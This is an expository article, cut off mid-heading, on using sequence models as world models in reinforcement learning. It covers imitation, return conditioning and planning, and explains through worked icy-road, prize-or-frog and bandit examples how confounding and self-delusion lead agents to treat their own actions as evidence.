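# Sequence models as world models: the risk of confusing prediction with control in reinforcement learning

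## Sequence models and three ways to act with them

A sequence model is a program that predicts each element of a sequence from the elements before it. Language models, which predict the next piece of a text, are the best-known kind, but the method suits anything that comes in order, such as video frames, moves in a game, or a robot's sensor readings and motor commands. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies how a program can choose actions to collect reward over time. A recording of someone taking actions is also a sequence, and a model that predicts such recordings well appears to contain much of what an agent needs. Since about 2019, researchers have built agents on that idea, using methods that look similar but require different knowledge.

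### Learning to predict a recording

The probability of a whole sequence splits, without any approximation, into a product of next-step predictions:

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". A model of long sequences therefore only has to learn to assign a probability to every possible next element. During training, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the element that actually came next. A probability of 0.9 gives a penalty of about 0.1, a probability of 0.5 about 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 about 4.6. This penalty is called the log-loss, or cross-entropy. Its average is lowest when the model's probabilities match the real frequencies. If drivers brake in 70 of 100 similar situations, for example, the best prediction for braking is 0.7. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) point out in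 *Shaking the foundations* that predicting in this way is optimal in expectation under log-loss and works under very broad conditions. It still works when hidden factors influence the sequence. If an unrecorded destination shapes a driver's route, each turn makes some destinations more likely than others, and the predictions sharpen accordingly.

*DrivingGPT* (Chen, Wang and Zhang, 2024) turns recorded drives into sequences of tokens, the discrete units that a language model works with. A compression network converts each front-camera image into 576 or 2,304 tokens from a vocabulary of 16,384. The car's motion up to the next frame (forward, sideways and turning) becomes three more tokens, each with 128 possible values. Image and action tokens alternate, frame by frame, and an ordinary language-model architecture learns to predict the next token. It learns how the scene continues after a given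 motion by predicting image tokens, and what the driver does next by predicting action tokens. The log-loss is computed the same way for both.

### The terms of reinforcement learning

The state is everything about the world that affects what happens next. On the road, it includes the positions and speeds of all the cars, the ice under the wheels and the intentions of the driver ahead. An agent usually receives only an observation, such as a camera image, which leaves out part of the state. This is called partial observability. Because of it, agents often use the history, which is the sequence of observations and actions so far, instead of the latest observation alone. A policy is a rule that assigns a probability P(a | h) to each action a given the history h.

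A log may also contain rewards, numbers that score each moment, such as a point for every ten metres of progress and a large deduction for a collision. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, and the return-to-go is the sum from the present moment to the end. Many methods give later rewards less weight. The usual aim is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

The behaviour policy is the person, program or rule that chose the actions in the log. A large log often mixes many such policies, some careful and some not. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent must learn from a fixed log, with no new trials. In online learning, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026), the agent's own actions produce new data, mostly inside simulators. Offline learning is attractive for driving because trial and error on public roads is dangerous,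 but the log contains only what its drivers did. Rawat also warns of a clash of vocabulary. In reinforcement learning, "prediction" traditionally means estimating the return of a fixed policy, and "control" means finding the best policy, whereas sequence models predict in the everyday sense of forecasting what comes next.

### Doing what the driver would do

The simplest way to act with a predictor is to sample the next action from P(a | h), the probability of each action given the history, and carry it out. This is imitation, and training a policy on recorded actions to imitate them is called behaviour cloning. Imitation needs no rewards or knowledge of consequences, only P(a | h), the probability that can be estimated most directly from the log.

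Behaviour cloning also copies whatever behaviour is in the log. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, notes that it rewards agreement with the demonstrator, so it has no explicit means of becoming better than the demonstrator. A model that predicts recorded drives very well can also drive badly in a closed loop, where its outputs affect its later inputs. Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, describe how small steering errors accumulate and carry the car into situations that the training data never contained.

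Some newer systems, known as world-action models, first predict a video of the future and then infer the action that leads to it. Yu (2026) proves in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* that this process, though it resembles planning, amounts to imitation when learning is perfect and futures are sampled faithfully. If 80% of the recorded drivers at a junction stop and 20% roll through, the model predicts a stationary car 80% of the time and infers braking, and predicts a moving car the other 20% and infers rolling. Its actions split 80 to 20, as they would have without the video, because it samples futures rather than choosing among them. A system that picks out a single future, or ranks several with a separate scorer, can behave differently. Predicting video can still bring practical gains, since it lets a model learn from far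 more data.

### Asking for a good result

If a log mixes good and bad driving, we want to imitate only the good driving. Supervised learning seems unable to do this, because it requires the right answer for every training example, and a reward shows only how well an action turned out, not which action would have been best. *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues, 2019) quotes Barto and Dietterich's 2004 conclusion that "in general, there is no way to do this".

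Hindsight avoids this problem. Every recorded stretch of driving, however poor, is a correct example of how to obtain the return it obtained. Schmidhuber (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, proposed feeding rewards in as commands instead of predicting them. The method of Srivastava and colleagues takes a desired return and a number of steps. It then gives the probability of each action among recorded stretches that began in the current state and obtained that return in that many steps. With few states, this probability can be found by counting what fraction of the matching stretches began with each action. When exact matches are too rare, a neural network replaces the counts. In their toy example, one action earns 2 points at once but leads to a state where the next step loses a point. A command for 2 points in one step selects that action, and so does a command for 1 point in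 two steps, while a command for 1 point in one step selects another.

*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes the best-known version, which uses the architecture behind GPT language models. Each time step contributes three tokens: the return-to-go, the state and the action. The network predicts the action from the last few dozen steps. Training penalises only errors in the action, because also predicting states and returns did not improve results. An operator first sets a target return. The network then outputs an action, the environment gives a reward, the program subtracts that reward from the target, and the cycle repeats.

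In a small example from the same work, a model trained only on random walks through a graph produced shortest paths when given the highest possible return as its target. On a standard set of simulated walking robots, where an expert scores 100, Decision Transformer averaged 74.7, against 63.9 for Conservative Q-Learning, a leading offline method, and 46.4 for plain behaviour cloning. It was competitive with Conservative Q-Learning on three of four Atari games but scored far lower on the fourth, Qbert. Chen and colleagues also tried cloning only the best-scoring part of each log. On most of the robot tasks, the best choice of how much to keep did about as well as Decision Transformer, which fits the idea that the model is doing imitation with a filter.

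Return conditioning uses P(a | h, R = r), where R is the return and r is the requested value. By Bayes' rule, this is proportional to P(a | h) · P(R = r | h, a), so an action gets a high probability if the behaviour policy often chose it and the desired return often followed. Return conditioning therefore favours actions that accompanied success in the log, even though those actions may deserve little credit when the success was largely due to luck.

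### Comparing what would follow

A third kind of agent predicts what would follow each of several candidate actions, rather than which action someone took. It scores the predicted outcomes and picks the action with the best score. For the car, that means predicting the next ten seconds if it brakes and if it changes lane. The agent needs P(o | h, do(a)), where o is the outcome and do(a) means that the agent sets the action regardless of what would normally have prompted it. The recording directly supplies only P(o | h, a), which describes what usually followed the action when the behaviour policy chose it.

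*Offline Reinforcement Learning as One Big Sequence Modeling Problem* (Janner, Li and Levine, 2021) uses a single network, the Trajectory Transformer, for imitation, goal-reaching and planning. The network splits each state and action into individual numbers and assigns each number to a bin, so a robot with ten state variables and three motors yields fourteen tokens per step: ten for the state, three for the action and one for the reward. Unlike Decision Transformer, it learns to predict all of them. It chooses actions by beam search, a language-processing method that extends many partial sequences at once and keeps only the best few. Keeping the most probable sequences produces imitation. Placing a desired final state at the front of the sequence makes the network generate paths that tend to lead there. For planning, the search keeps the sequences with the highest predicted reward, including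 an estimate of rewards still to come.

This planner draws its candidate actions from the network's predictions, so it seldom evaluates actions the behaviour policy would not have taken. Janner and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because an unrestricted search can find actions whose value the model badly misestimates.

Other systems plan in advance. They train a policy by trial and error on experience generated by the learned model, and the policy then acts without search. The Dreamer agents work this way. In *Minecraft*, obtaining a diamond takes experienced players about 20 minutes and a long chain of preparatory steps. The version in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) was the first to learn to do this from scratch without human data, using 100 million steps of play in the game. Its successor Dreamer 4, in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025),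 was the first to learn it from recordings alone, with no practice in the real game, and it outperformed agents built on behaviour cloning.

The two approaches can also be combined. Goff and colleagues at the driver-assistance company comma.ai built a learned simulator that takes past camera images and the car's next position and generates the next image. A driving policy trains inside it, where its own steering affects the images it receives next. Plain imitation never provides this feedback. The policy still learns to drive like a human. A companion model receives one second of video from further along the recorded drive and generates a human-like path towards that point, which the policy learns to match. The company has deployed the resulting policy in a real driver-assistance system.

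The harder probability is useful because it can let a policy outperform the demonstrator instead of only imitating it. Yu shows that if a model gives the true consequences of every action that matters, and the optimisation is exact, the resulting policy performs as well as the best available policy.

### Two senses of "world model"

Models that predict consequences are often called world models, but the term is now used for many other models too. In *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish two senses. In the narrow sense, a world model takes actions as input and predicts what would happen if the agent took them, and how good that would be. In the broad sense, it is any model that predicts or generates future states of the world, with or without actions. The narrow sense is older and comes from control engineering and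 reinforcement learning. The broad sense became more common as video generators improved, partly because video is plentiful and recordings with reliable action labels are not. Zhu, for example, uses a broad definition.

An agent needs a world model in the narrow sense, and evidence that a model is good in the broad sense does not show that it meets this need. Suppose that braking always stops the car before a junction and not braking always carries it across. If a tester tries both actions equally often, a video model without an action input can do no better than give each future a probability of one half, and a log-loss of about 0.7 remains however long it trains. Every video it generates may still look natural. Yu proves that, in general, the remaining error is at least the information the action carries about the outcome. Adding an action input makes it possible to close this gap but does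 not guarantee that the model responds to the input correctly. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence*, a 2026 survey, likewise holds that a plausible future does not show that actions control the model's predictions faithfully or that the predictions are useful for decisions.

Ortega and colleagues ask whether a program may drive by sampling the next action from a model that predicts an expert driver well. They answer no, unless further assumptions hold, for instance that the model has access to everything relevant that the expert acted on and that the expert's policy stays fixed. Yet agents trained on recordings sometimes work, as Decision Transformer and Dreamer 4 show. What must be true of the recording, and of the way an agent uses the model, before a good predictor is safe to act on?

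## Predicting what follows an action and predicting what it causes

A recorded action is evidence about the circumstances in which someone chose it. When a driver brakes, for example, there is probably something ahead. This inference improves predictions of what comes next in the recording, but it fails when another agent chooses the action for its own reasons. A model that relies on it can predict the recording perfectly and still recommend the wrong action.

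### The icy road

Suppose roads are icy on half of all trips. The driver can see the ice and drives slowly on 90% of icy trips and 10% of dry ones. Over 10,000 trips, the expected numbers are as follows.

| Road | Speed | Trips | Accidents | Accident rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Icy | Slow | 4,500 | 450 | 0.10 |
| Icy | Fast | 500 | 150 | 0.30 |
| Dry | Slow | 500 | 5 | 0.01 |
| Dry | Fast | 4,500 | 135 | 0.03 |

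On either surface, driving fast triples the risk. Suppose the log records the speed and outcome of each trip but not whether the road was icy. It holds 5,000 slow trips with 455 accidents, a rate of 0.091, and 5,000 fast trips with 285 accidents, a rate of 0.057. A model trained on this log minimizes log-loss by predicting exactly those two rates. An agent that relies on the model to avoid accidents will drive fast.

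The agent will then drive fast on both icy and dry roads, and its accident rate will be ½ × 0.30 + ½ × 0.03 = 0.165. Driving slowly everywhere would have given a rate of ½ × 0.10 + ½ × 0.01 = 0.055. The human driver whose trips the agent learned from had a rate of 0.074, less than half the agent's.

The figure of 0.057 is still a correct prediction. 5.7% of this driver's fast trips end in an accident, because the driver mostly goes fast when the road is dry. Testing the model on new trips by the same driver would confirm it. *Do-JEPA* (2026), a proposal for training world models on simulated interventions, makes the more general point that when causes are hidden, a model can fit the log by attributing an effect to the wrong variable, and its prediction error does not reveal the mistake.

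Plain imitation also goes wrong here. The driver goes slowly on half of all trips. An imitator that cannot see the ice goes slowly just as often, but on random trips, and its accident rate is 0.11. Yu notes that copying the recorded action frequencies may not reproduce a demonstrator's results when the demonstrator used private information.

### Seeing a speed and setting one

The rates in the log, P(o | a), are observational predictions because they describe trips on which the behaviour policy chose the speed. The agent will set the speed itself, so it needs an interventional prediction, P(o | do(a)).

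The do-operator comes from the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) defines it using a structural causal model, a set of rules, one per variable, that determine each variable from other variables and random outside factors. The icy road example needs three rules. Chance determines whether the road is icy. The driver's habits determine the speed from the state of the road, with some randomness. The road, the speed and further chance determine whether there is an accident. To calculate P(accident | do(slow)), we replace the rule for speed with "speed = slow", leave the other rules unchanged, and work out how often accidents happen. Replacing the driver's habits with a different policy is also an intervention, even if the new policy responds to observations.

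A causal graph shows which variables directly influence which others, but not how strongly. In this graph, arrows run from ice to speed and from both ice and speed to accident. Ice is a confounder because it influences both the action and the outcome, and it is a hidden confounder if it is missing from the log. Setting the speed from outside removes the arrow from ice to speed. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (Venkatesh and Malikopoulos, 2025) describes a change of policy as the removal of a similar arrow. While the expert acts, an arrow runs from the hidden context to the action. Switching to a policy that cannot observe the context removes this arrow, so the recorded probabilities no longer apply.

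Two routes through the graph connect speed with accidents. One follows the arrow from speed to accident, and is the effect that the agent wants to know. The other goes backwards from speed to ice and then forwards to accident, and is called a back-door path. If the log does record the ice, a calculation called back-door adjustment removes the contribution of that path. With z standing for the state of the road:

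P(o | a) = Σ_z P(o | a, z) · P(z | a)

P(o | do(a)) = Σ_z P(o | a, z) · P(z)

The two lines differ only in their weights. The upper line weights each road surface by its share of the trips driven at that speed. Since 90% of the slow trips were icy, the result for slow driving is 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.091. The adjusted line weights each surface by its share of all trips, which gives 0.055.

The adjustment is correct only if the causal arrows point the right way. Suppose we relabel "icy" as "overtaken" and "dry" as "not overtaken" in the first column of the table, and suppose that slow driving provokes overtaking. The numbers stay the same, but being overtaken is a consequence of speed. A car forced to drive slowly will therefore be overtaken on 90% of its trips, its accident rate really will be 0.091, and adjusting would give the wrong answer. Ortega and colleagues stress that conditioning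 requires only the probabilities, whereas evaluating an intervention also requires the causal structure, and they show that reversing one arrow changes the result.

### When the log is enough

Most agents have access to a history h. Yang, Sun and Zhao (2026) prove in *WhatIf* that P(o | h, a) equals P(o | h, do(a)) under two main conditions. First, the recorded history must contain everything the behaviour policy used that also affects the outcome. Second, the behaviour policy must sometimes have taken action a in situations like h, a condition called action coverage.

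The requirement on the history allows many facts to stay hidden. Suppose the driver cannot see the ice either and goes slowly on half of all trips for unrelated reasons. Half of the slow trips and half of the fast trips are then icy, and the log shows accident rates of 0.055 and 0.165, which are the true effects. The ice makes each outcome uncertain, but the speed carries no information about the ice. The proof by Yang and colleagues rests on this point. The probability of what follows an action and the probability of what the action causes are both averages over the unknown physical facts. The two averages use the same weights if the policy looked only at h, because the action then adds nothing to what h already reveals about those facts. Partial observability therefore causes no confounding by itself. Confounding can arise when the behaviour policy had information that the log lacks, but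 only if that information is relevant to the outcome. A driver's impatience, for example, does not bias the estimates if it affects accidents only through the speed.

The log may also lack coverage, which is a separate problem. If the driver had slowed down on every icy trip, the log would contain no data on fast driving on ice, even if it recorded the ice. A demonstrator who always responds to a given situation in the same competent way leaves little evidence about the alternatives.

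Yu quantifies the gap with a small example. A behaviour policy always takes action A, which is worth ½. Action B, which it never takes, is worth 1 in one possible world and 0 in another. A learner that has only the log must choose B with the same probability p in both worlds. It loses (1 − p)/2 on average where B is good and p/2 where B is bad, so even the best choice, p = ½, loses ¼ in the worst case. An imitator never tries B and can lose ½. A single trial of B reveals which world the learner is in and brings the loss to zero.

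Poor coverage also lets a network learn to ignore the action it receives as input. When nearly every situation in the training data comes with its own usual action, the model can predict the next state from the situation alone. *AnyGoal* (2026) describes the result as an action-conditioned model that has degenerated into a model of behaviour, which predicts what the behaviour policy would have brought about, regardless of the action a planner proposes.

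### Simulators, operators and human video

A fully logged simulator usually satisfies the requirement on the history, because a program chose the actions and the log contains the inputs it used. Yu and colleagues say the same of many tabletop robot set-ups, as long as the log captures what the controller knew and every action reaches the robot through a recorded channel. Engineers still need to check coverage, but they can reset a simulator and try the missing actions.

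Simulated data can still be confounded. If the program that generated the data could read every object's exact position from the simulator's memory, but the learner gets only images, the log omits information that influenced the actions. *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (2026) warns that this sensor mismatch can produce biased policies that perform poorly when deployed.

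A person who steers a robot by remote control often has the same advantage over the learner. Suppose the operator can see that a cup is full, but the robot's cameras don't show it. The operator moves full cups slowly, but they still spill more often, so slow movement is correlated with spills in the log. Medical records have the same problem. Venkatesh and Malikopoulos point to doctors who choose treatments partly based on early warning signs or clinical intuition that no one writes down.

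*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) includes a numerical example in which a physician gives one treatment to the oldest fifth of patients, who would not recover under either treatment, and a second treatment to everyone else. With one choice of the numbers, the recorded recovery rate is zero for the first treatment and 0.375 for the second. Yet the first treatment would cure 40% of patients if everyone received it, and the second only 30%. The log also has a coverage problem that recording patients' ages would not fix, because no younger patient received the first treatment.

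For the robot operator case, Yang and colleagues list several ways to address the confounding. Engineers can log the operator's extra information or have the robot choose some of its actions at random. If neither is possible, they can look for recorded variables that stand in for the missing one or model the confounder explicitly, but these last two options need further assumptions.

Human video is the hardest of these cases. The clips don't record motor commands, so developers use another model to infer the actions from the images. The clips also omit much of what the person knew or felt, such as the weight of a pan. Yu and colleagues conclude that such data generally do not determine the effects of actions, even if researchers can reset the scene and try again, because the model that infers the actions is itself learned and makes errors. The equality between the two probabilities assumes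 that the recorded action produced the recorded outcome, but an inferred action may not be the one the person took. Any claim about how well the model predicts the effects of actions therefore applies to the whole chain of models, including the one that inferred the actions.

### Two worlds with the same log

A larger network or a longer log of speeds and outcomes would not show whether driving slowly causes accidents, because worlds with different causes can produce the same statistics. In a second world, the roads are never icy and the driver picks a speed by tossing a coin. Slow cars have accidents on 9.1% of trips, because other drivers run into them, and fast cars have accidents on 5.7%. The log from the icy world has the same accident rates, and half its trips are also slow.

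| | Log: slow | Log: fast | Setting slow | Setting fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World with ice | 0.091 | 0.057 | 0.055 | 0.165 |
| World with coin toss | 0.091 | 0.057 | 0.091 | 0.057 |

With unlimited data, the best possible network makes the same predictions and has the same log-loss in both worlds, but the agent should drive slowly in one and fast in the other. No method that receives only this log can be right in both, since its input is the same. More trips logged the same way would make the estimates of 0.091 and 0.057 more precise without showing which world the agent is in. A few trips at randomly chosen speeds would begin to distinguish the two.

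Yu proves the general point with an even simpler pair of worlds. A demonstrator sees a hidden coin and takes action 1 for heads and action 0 for tails. In one world the outcome copies the action, and in the other it copies the coin. The action and outcome therefore always match in the logs from both worlds. But if an agent sets the action to 1 regardless of the coin, the outcome is 1 every time in the first world and half the time in the second.

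The causal hierarchy theorem states how common this situation is. Bareinboim and colleagues sort questions into three layers: associational questions about which events tend to occur together, as in P(o | a); interventional questions about what happens if we set a variable, as in P(o | do(a)); and counterfactual questions about what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. For a given system, a higher layer "collapses" to a lower one if the answers to all lower-layer questions determine the answers to all higher-layer questions. That is, every structural causal model that agrees with the system on the lower layer also agrees with it on the higher layer.

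According to the theorem, layers almost never collapse. Among all structural causal models over a finite set of observed variables, those in which any layer collapses have measure zero, so a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being one of them. The proof gives a stronger result for the step from association to intervention. For every system, there is another model that fits the observational data perfectly but gives a different effect for some intervention, and neither more observational data nor more computation helps to tell them apart.

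Causal inference from recordings is still possible, as Bareinboim and colleagues emphasise. The theorem concerns what follows from the data without further assumptions. If we know that the ice was there before the driver chose a speed, that nothing else influenced both speed and accidents, and that the log records the ice, then back-door adjustment gives the right answer with no data beyond the recording. The knowledge about the causal arrows must come from a source other than the recorded frequencies.

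### What would have happened on this trip

Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee illustrate the upper two layers with a car. "If I brake hard, will I avoid an accident?" is an interventional question. "Was it the hard braking that prevented the accident?" is counterfactual, because it is about how an event that has already happened would have gone without the hard braking.

Even perfect experiments can leave counterfactual questions open, such as whether a car that crashed while going fast on ice would also have crashed at low speed. The accident rates on ice are 0.30 for fast driving and 0.10 for slow. If every hazard that makes a slow car crash would also make a fast one crash, then out of 100 icy trips, 10 would end in a crash at either speed and 20 only at high speed. Slowing down would then have prevented two thirds of the fast crashes. If the hazards at the two speeds are unrelated, only 3 of the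 30 trips that crash at high speed would also crash at low speed. Slowing down would then have prevented 90% of the fast crashes, but 7 trips in 100 would crash only at low speed. Both accounts fit every experiment that sets the speed at random, because no trip can take place at two speeds at once.

Yang and colleagues prove that, for robots too, two models can agree on the effect of every action and still disagree on how often switching from one action to another would do harm in the same physical situation. Counterfactual reasoning means inferring the hidden circumstances from what happened, changing only the action, and predicting the outcome again under those circumstances. Engineers can make this comparison in a simulator because they can copy its state and random numbers exactly, then run both actions.

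An agent that chooses the action with the highest expected reward does not need counterfactuals. Driving slowly is the better choice under both accounts of the icy crash, and the average difference between the speeds is the same in each. Counterfactuals matter for assigning blame, learning from a single failure, or avoiding changes of plan that would make some cases worse. Papers on world models often use "counterfactual" more loosely, for any question about an action that is not in the log. Yu and colleagues take the word in such titles to mean "interventional".

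### Why reinforcement learning seldom meets the problem

Reinforcement learning textbooks write the probability of the next state as P(s′ | s, a), with an ordinary vertical bar and no do-operator, and their methods work. According to Ortega and colleagues, this works because the agent in control and reinforcement learning stands outside the probabilistic model. An action is an input that selects one distribution from a family, and it has no probability of its own. The model has no rule that produces the action, so it has no arrow from a hidden cause to the action, and conditioning on the action already means intervening on it.

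The usual way of collecting data makes this reading safe. An online agent chooses its actions from its own history, possibly with some added randomness, so nothing outside that history except chance can have influenced them. Exploration ensures that the data covers the different actions. If an agent that cannot see the ice tries both speeds at random, estimates from its own log will approach 0.055 and 0.165. *Causal Reinforcement Learning using Observational and Interventional Data* (2021) notes that an agent with enough experience of its own will eventually learn the right effects, even if it also has a log from someone with privileged information.

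Offline learning uses the same notation but loses this protection. A table of transition probabilities looks the same whether it came from observation or experiment, so a planner given only the table cannot distinguish the two. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee construct a toy shop in which unrecorded stocking errors affect both the manager's orders and the next day's stock. In the log, when the shop is empty and the manager orders nothing, the shop is full the next day with probability 0.1. If an agent takes over and orders nothing in the same state, the probability is 0.82.

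A sequence model trained on recordings predicts the actions along with everything else in the sequence. It assigns each action a probability, and each action is evidence about the rest of the sequence, much as an expert's choice between two boxes is evidence of which one holds a prize.

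## When a model treats its own actions as evidence

Ortega and colleagues use a game they call prize-or-frog to isolate what goes wrong when a model that has learned to predict an expert starts to choose the actions itself. One box holds a prize and another holds a frog, and both arrangements are equally likely. The expert knows the arrangement and always opens the box with the prize.

Each recording of the game includes which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew. The expert opens box 1 in half of the recordings and box 2 in the other half, and always finds a prize, never a frog. A model trained on these recordings therefore predicts that the expert will open each box with probability ½ and, given the expert's choice, predicts a prize with probability 1. Both predictions are correct for every future game that the expert plays.

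Now let the model play. It samples a box from its own prediction, which amounts to tossing a coin, and the coin picks box 1. The model then predicts the contents just as it did for the expert, and gives the prize a probability of 1. If the coin had picked box 2, it would have been equally certain of a prize there. The true chance is ½ in either case. This error is self-delusion: the model updates its beliefs about the world on an action it chose itself, as if an informed expert had chosen it. ("Belief" here means only the probability that a model assigns to a possibility.)

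### The factor to drop

Let θ stand for the hidden arrangement, a for the action and o for the outcome. Bayes' rule can update the probability of θ in two ways:

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". To get probabilities, we calculate the right-hand side for every possible θ and divide each result by the sum of the results. The lines differ by one factor, P(a | θ), which is the probability that the expert would take action a if θ were true. We include it when the expert acted, because the expert's choice depended on θ. The model's choice depended only on the history and a random number, so it was equally likely under every θ and gives no evidence about which one is true. Both lines include P(o | θ, a), because the contents of a box depend on the arrangement, regardless of who opens it. Ortega and colleagues conclude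 that an agent can learn from the effects of its actions but not from the actions themselves.

Before the box is opened there is no outcome, so the right-hand sides reduce to P(θ) · P(a | θ) in the upper line and P(θ) in the lower. If the model chooses box 1, the upper line gives ½ × 1 for "prize in box 1" and ½ × 0 for "prize in box 2", which makes box 1 certain. The lower line leaves both at ½. Suppose the model then opens box 1 and finds the frog. The lower line correctly puts the prize in box 2. The upper line gives zero for both arrangements, since the first would have produced a prize and the second would have sent the expert to the other box. Bayes' rule then requires dividing by zero, because opening box 1 and finding the frog has zero probability under the recordings.

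Ortega and colleagues mention a parallel in the brain. When the motor system issues a command, it also sends a copy to the sensory system, which can then discount the sensations the movement causes. Some neuroscientists think this is why people cannot tickle themselves.

With a single choice, self-delusion is the same mistake as in the icy road example, where a chosen speed was treated as evidence about the ice. In a series of choices, the mistaken belief also influences the next action.

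### A bandit with five arms

A multi-armed bandit is a slot machine with several arms that pay out at different rates. In Ortega and colleagues' version, the best of five arms pays with probability 0.75 and each of the others pays with probability 0.25. The expert knows which arm is best but pulls it with probability only 0.6, and pulls each of the others with probability 0.1. The imitating model isn't told which arm is best, so at the start of each game it assigns each arm a 1/5 probability of being the best.

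Suppose the model pulls arm 3 and gets no reward. If it conditions on its own pull, arm 3 has a weight of 1/5 × 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.030, and each of the other four has 1/5 × 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.015. The weights add up to 0.090, so the belief in arm 3 rises from 1/5 to 1/3 despite the lack of reward. If the model treats the pull as an intervention, it drops the factors 0.6 and 0.1. Arm 3 then has a weight of 0.05 and each other arm 0.15, for a total of 0.65, and the belief in arm 3 falls to 1/13, or about 0.08.

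The figure of 1/3 is correct if the expert made the pull. In 1,000 games, the expert starts with arm 3 about 200 times, and arm 3 is the best arm in 120 of those games. It fails to pay in 30 of those 120 and in 60 of the other 80, so it is the best arm in 30 of the 90 failures, or 1/3. A model that picks its first arm blindly also starts with arm 3 about 200 times, but arm 3 is the best arm in only 40 of those games. It fails to pay in 10 of those 40 and in 120 of the other 160, so it is the best arm in 10 of the 130 failures, or 1/13.

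The cause of the error is easier to see in the odds of arm 3 against any one of the other arms. Conditioning on the pull multiplies these odds by 0.6/0.1 = 6, and the missing reward multiplies them by 0.25/0.75 = 1/3. Each unrewarded pull therefore doubles the odds when it should cut them to a third.

| Unrewarded pulls of arm 3 | Belief in arm 3, conditioning on pulls | Correct belief in arm 3 |
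|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.077 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.027 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.009 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.003 |
| 5 | 0.89 | 0.001 |

The error reinforces itself because the model imitates an expert who favours the best arm. As the model assigns a higher probability to arm 3 being the best, it becomes more likely to pull arm 3 again. The probability of pulling arm 3 rises from 0.20 at the start to 0.54 after five failures in a row.

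Rewards do not reliably correct the mistake. For example, a model that is almost certain a wrong arm is the best might pull that arm in 60% of rounds and the actual best arm in 10%. In a typical round (using the geometric average), counting its own pulls as evidence multiplies the odds of the wrong arm against the best one by about 2.4, and the outcomes multiply them by about 0.7. The odds therefore grow by a factor of about 1.7 per round, so the wrong belief tends to become firmer. If the model counted only the outcomes, the odds would shrink by about a third per round.

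A model in this state earns 0.30 per pull on average. That is less than the 0.55 earned by the expert it was trained to imitate, and even less than the 0.35 it would earn by pulling arms at random.

Ortega and colleagues ran a short simulation with three games of twenty pulls for each kind of update. When the model conditioned on its own pulls, it settled on a wrong arm in two of the three games. In one of these, it pulled that arm 19 times out of 20, though the arm paid only five times. When the model treated its pulls as interventions, it tried more arms early on. Over the last five rounds of those three games, it chose the best arm in 14 of 15 pulls.

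The three games only illustrate the mistake, and the simulation used exact formulas. In *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (2022), Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues tested whether a neural network learns the same mistake from data. They trained recurrent networks, which carry a memory from step to step, to imitate the expert in 100-pull games of this bandit. The networks' choices closely matched those of the exact conditioning formula on both the expert's games and their own. On their own games, they did much worse than the expert. The researchers generated new expert data for every training update, so a shortage of examples cannot explain the failure. The networks had learned to predict the expert well, which requires treating past pulls as evidence.

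Self-delusion is different from the build-up of small steering errors in cloned driving policies. Vuorio and colleagues point out that those errors can build up without any hidden factor. According to Ortega and colleagues, self-delusion remains no matter how flexible the model is or how much data it receives.

### The Bayesian control rule

The problem was known before large sequence models existed. In *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting*, Ortega and Braun (2008) consider a designer who has a suitable controller for each of several possible environments but does not know which environment the agent will face. Each controller consists of predictions about what the environment will do and a policy for acting in it. The designer wants a single agent that behaves as much as possible like the controller suited to the environment it faces.

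Relative entropy measures the distance between the agent and the right controller as the average number of extra bits needed to encode a sequence using the wrong probabilities. For an agent that only watches, the known best solution is a mixture of all the hypotheses, weighted by their probabilities under Bayes' rule. Applying the same method to an agent that acts produces a mixture that also updates its weights on its own outputs.

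Ortega and Braun illustrate the difficulty with a statistician who is modelling a series of numbers. She observes x₁, updates her model, and uses it to simulate a second number, x₂. She would not count x₂ as new data, since it came from her own model. Then she learns that the source will use x₂ to produce x₃. She now needs x₂ to interpret x₃, but she still must not count x₂ as evidence about the source. The do-operator lets her condition x₃ on x₂ without updating the model on x₂ itself.

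If m labels the possible controllers, the resulting Bayesian control rule chooses the next action with probability

P(aₜ₊₁ | do(a₁, …, aₜ), o₁, …, oₜ) = Σ_m P(aₜ₊₁ | m, h) · P(m | do(a₁, …, aₜ), o₁, …, oₜ)

where h is the history. Every controller proposes an action, and the better its predictions have been, the more its proposal counts. These weights change only when an observation arrives. Ortega and Braun prove that this rule is the unique solution to the designer's problem once past actions count as interventions.

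*A Bayesian Rule for Adaptive Control based on Causal Interventions* (Ortega and Braun, 2009) compares the two mixtures in a small simulation. One controller outputs a 1 with probability 0.9 and expects to observe a 1 with probability 0.6. The other outputs and expects a 0 with the same probabilities. The agent that followed the control rule always converged on the right controller, while the naive mixture sometimes converged on the wrong one. The naive mixture made this error because an action shifts its odds by a factor of 9, while an observation shifts them by a factor of only 1.5. Undoing one misleading action therefore takes a surplus of more than five contrary observations.

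The control rule does not always converge either. The convergence proof covers a finite set of controllers and needs two conditions. First, evidence against wrong hypotheses must build up at a reasonably stable rate across runs. Second, if an agent following the right policy cannot tell two hypotheses apart, both must imply the same policy. Otherwise the agent may never collect the evidence it needs to choose between the two policies.

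### How Thompson sampling follows

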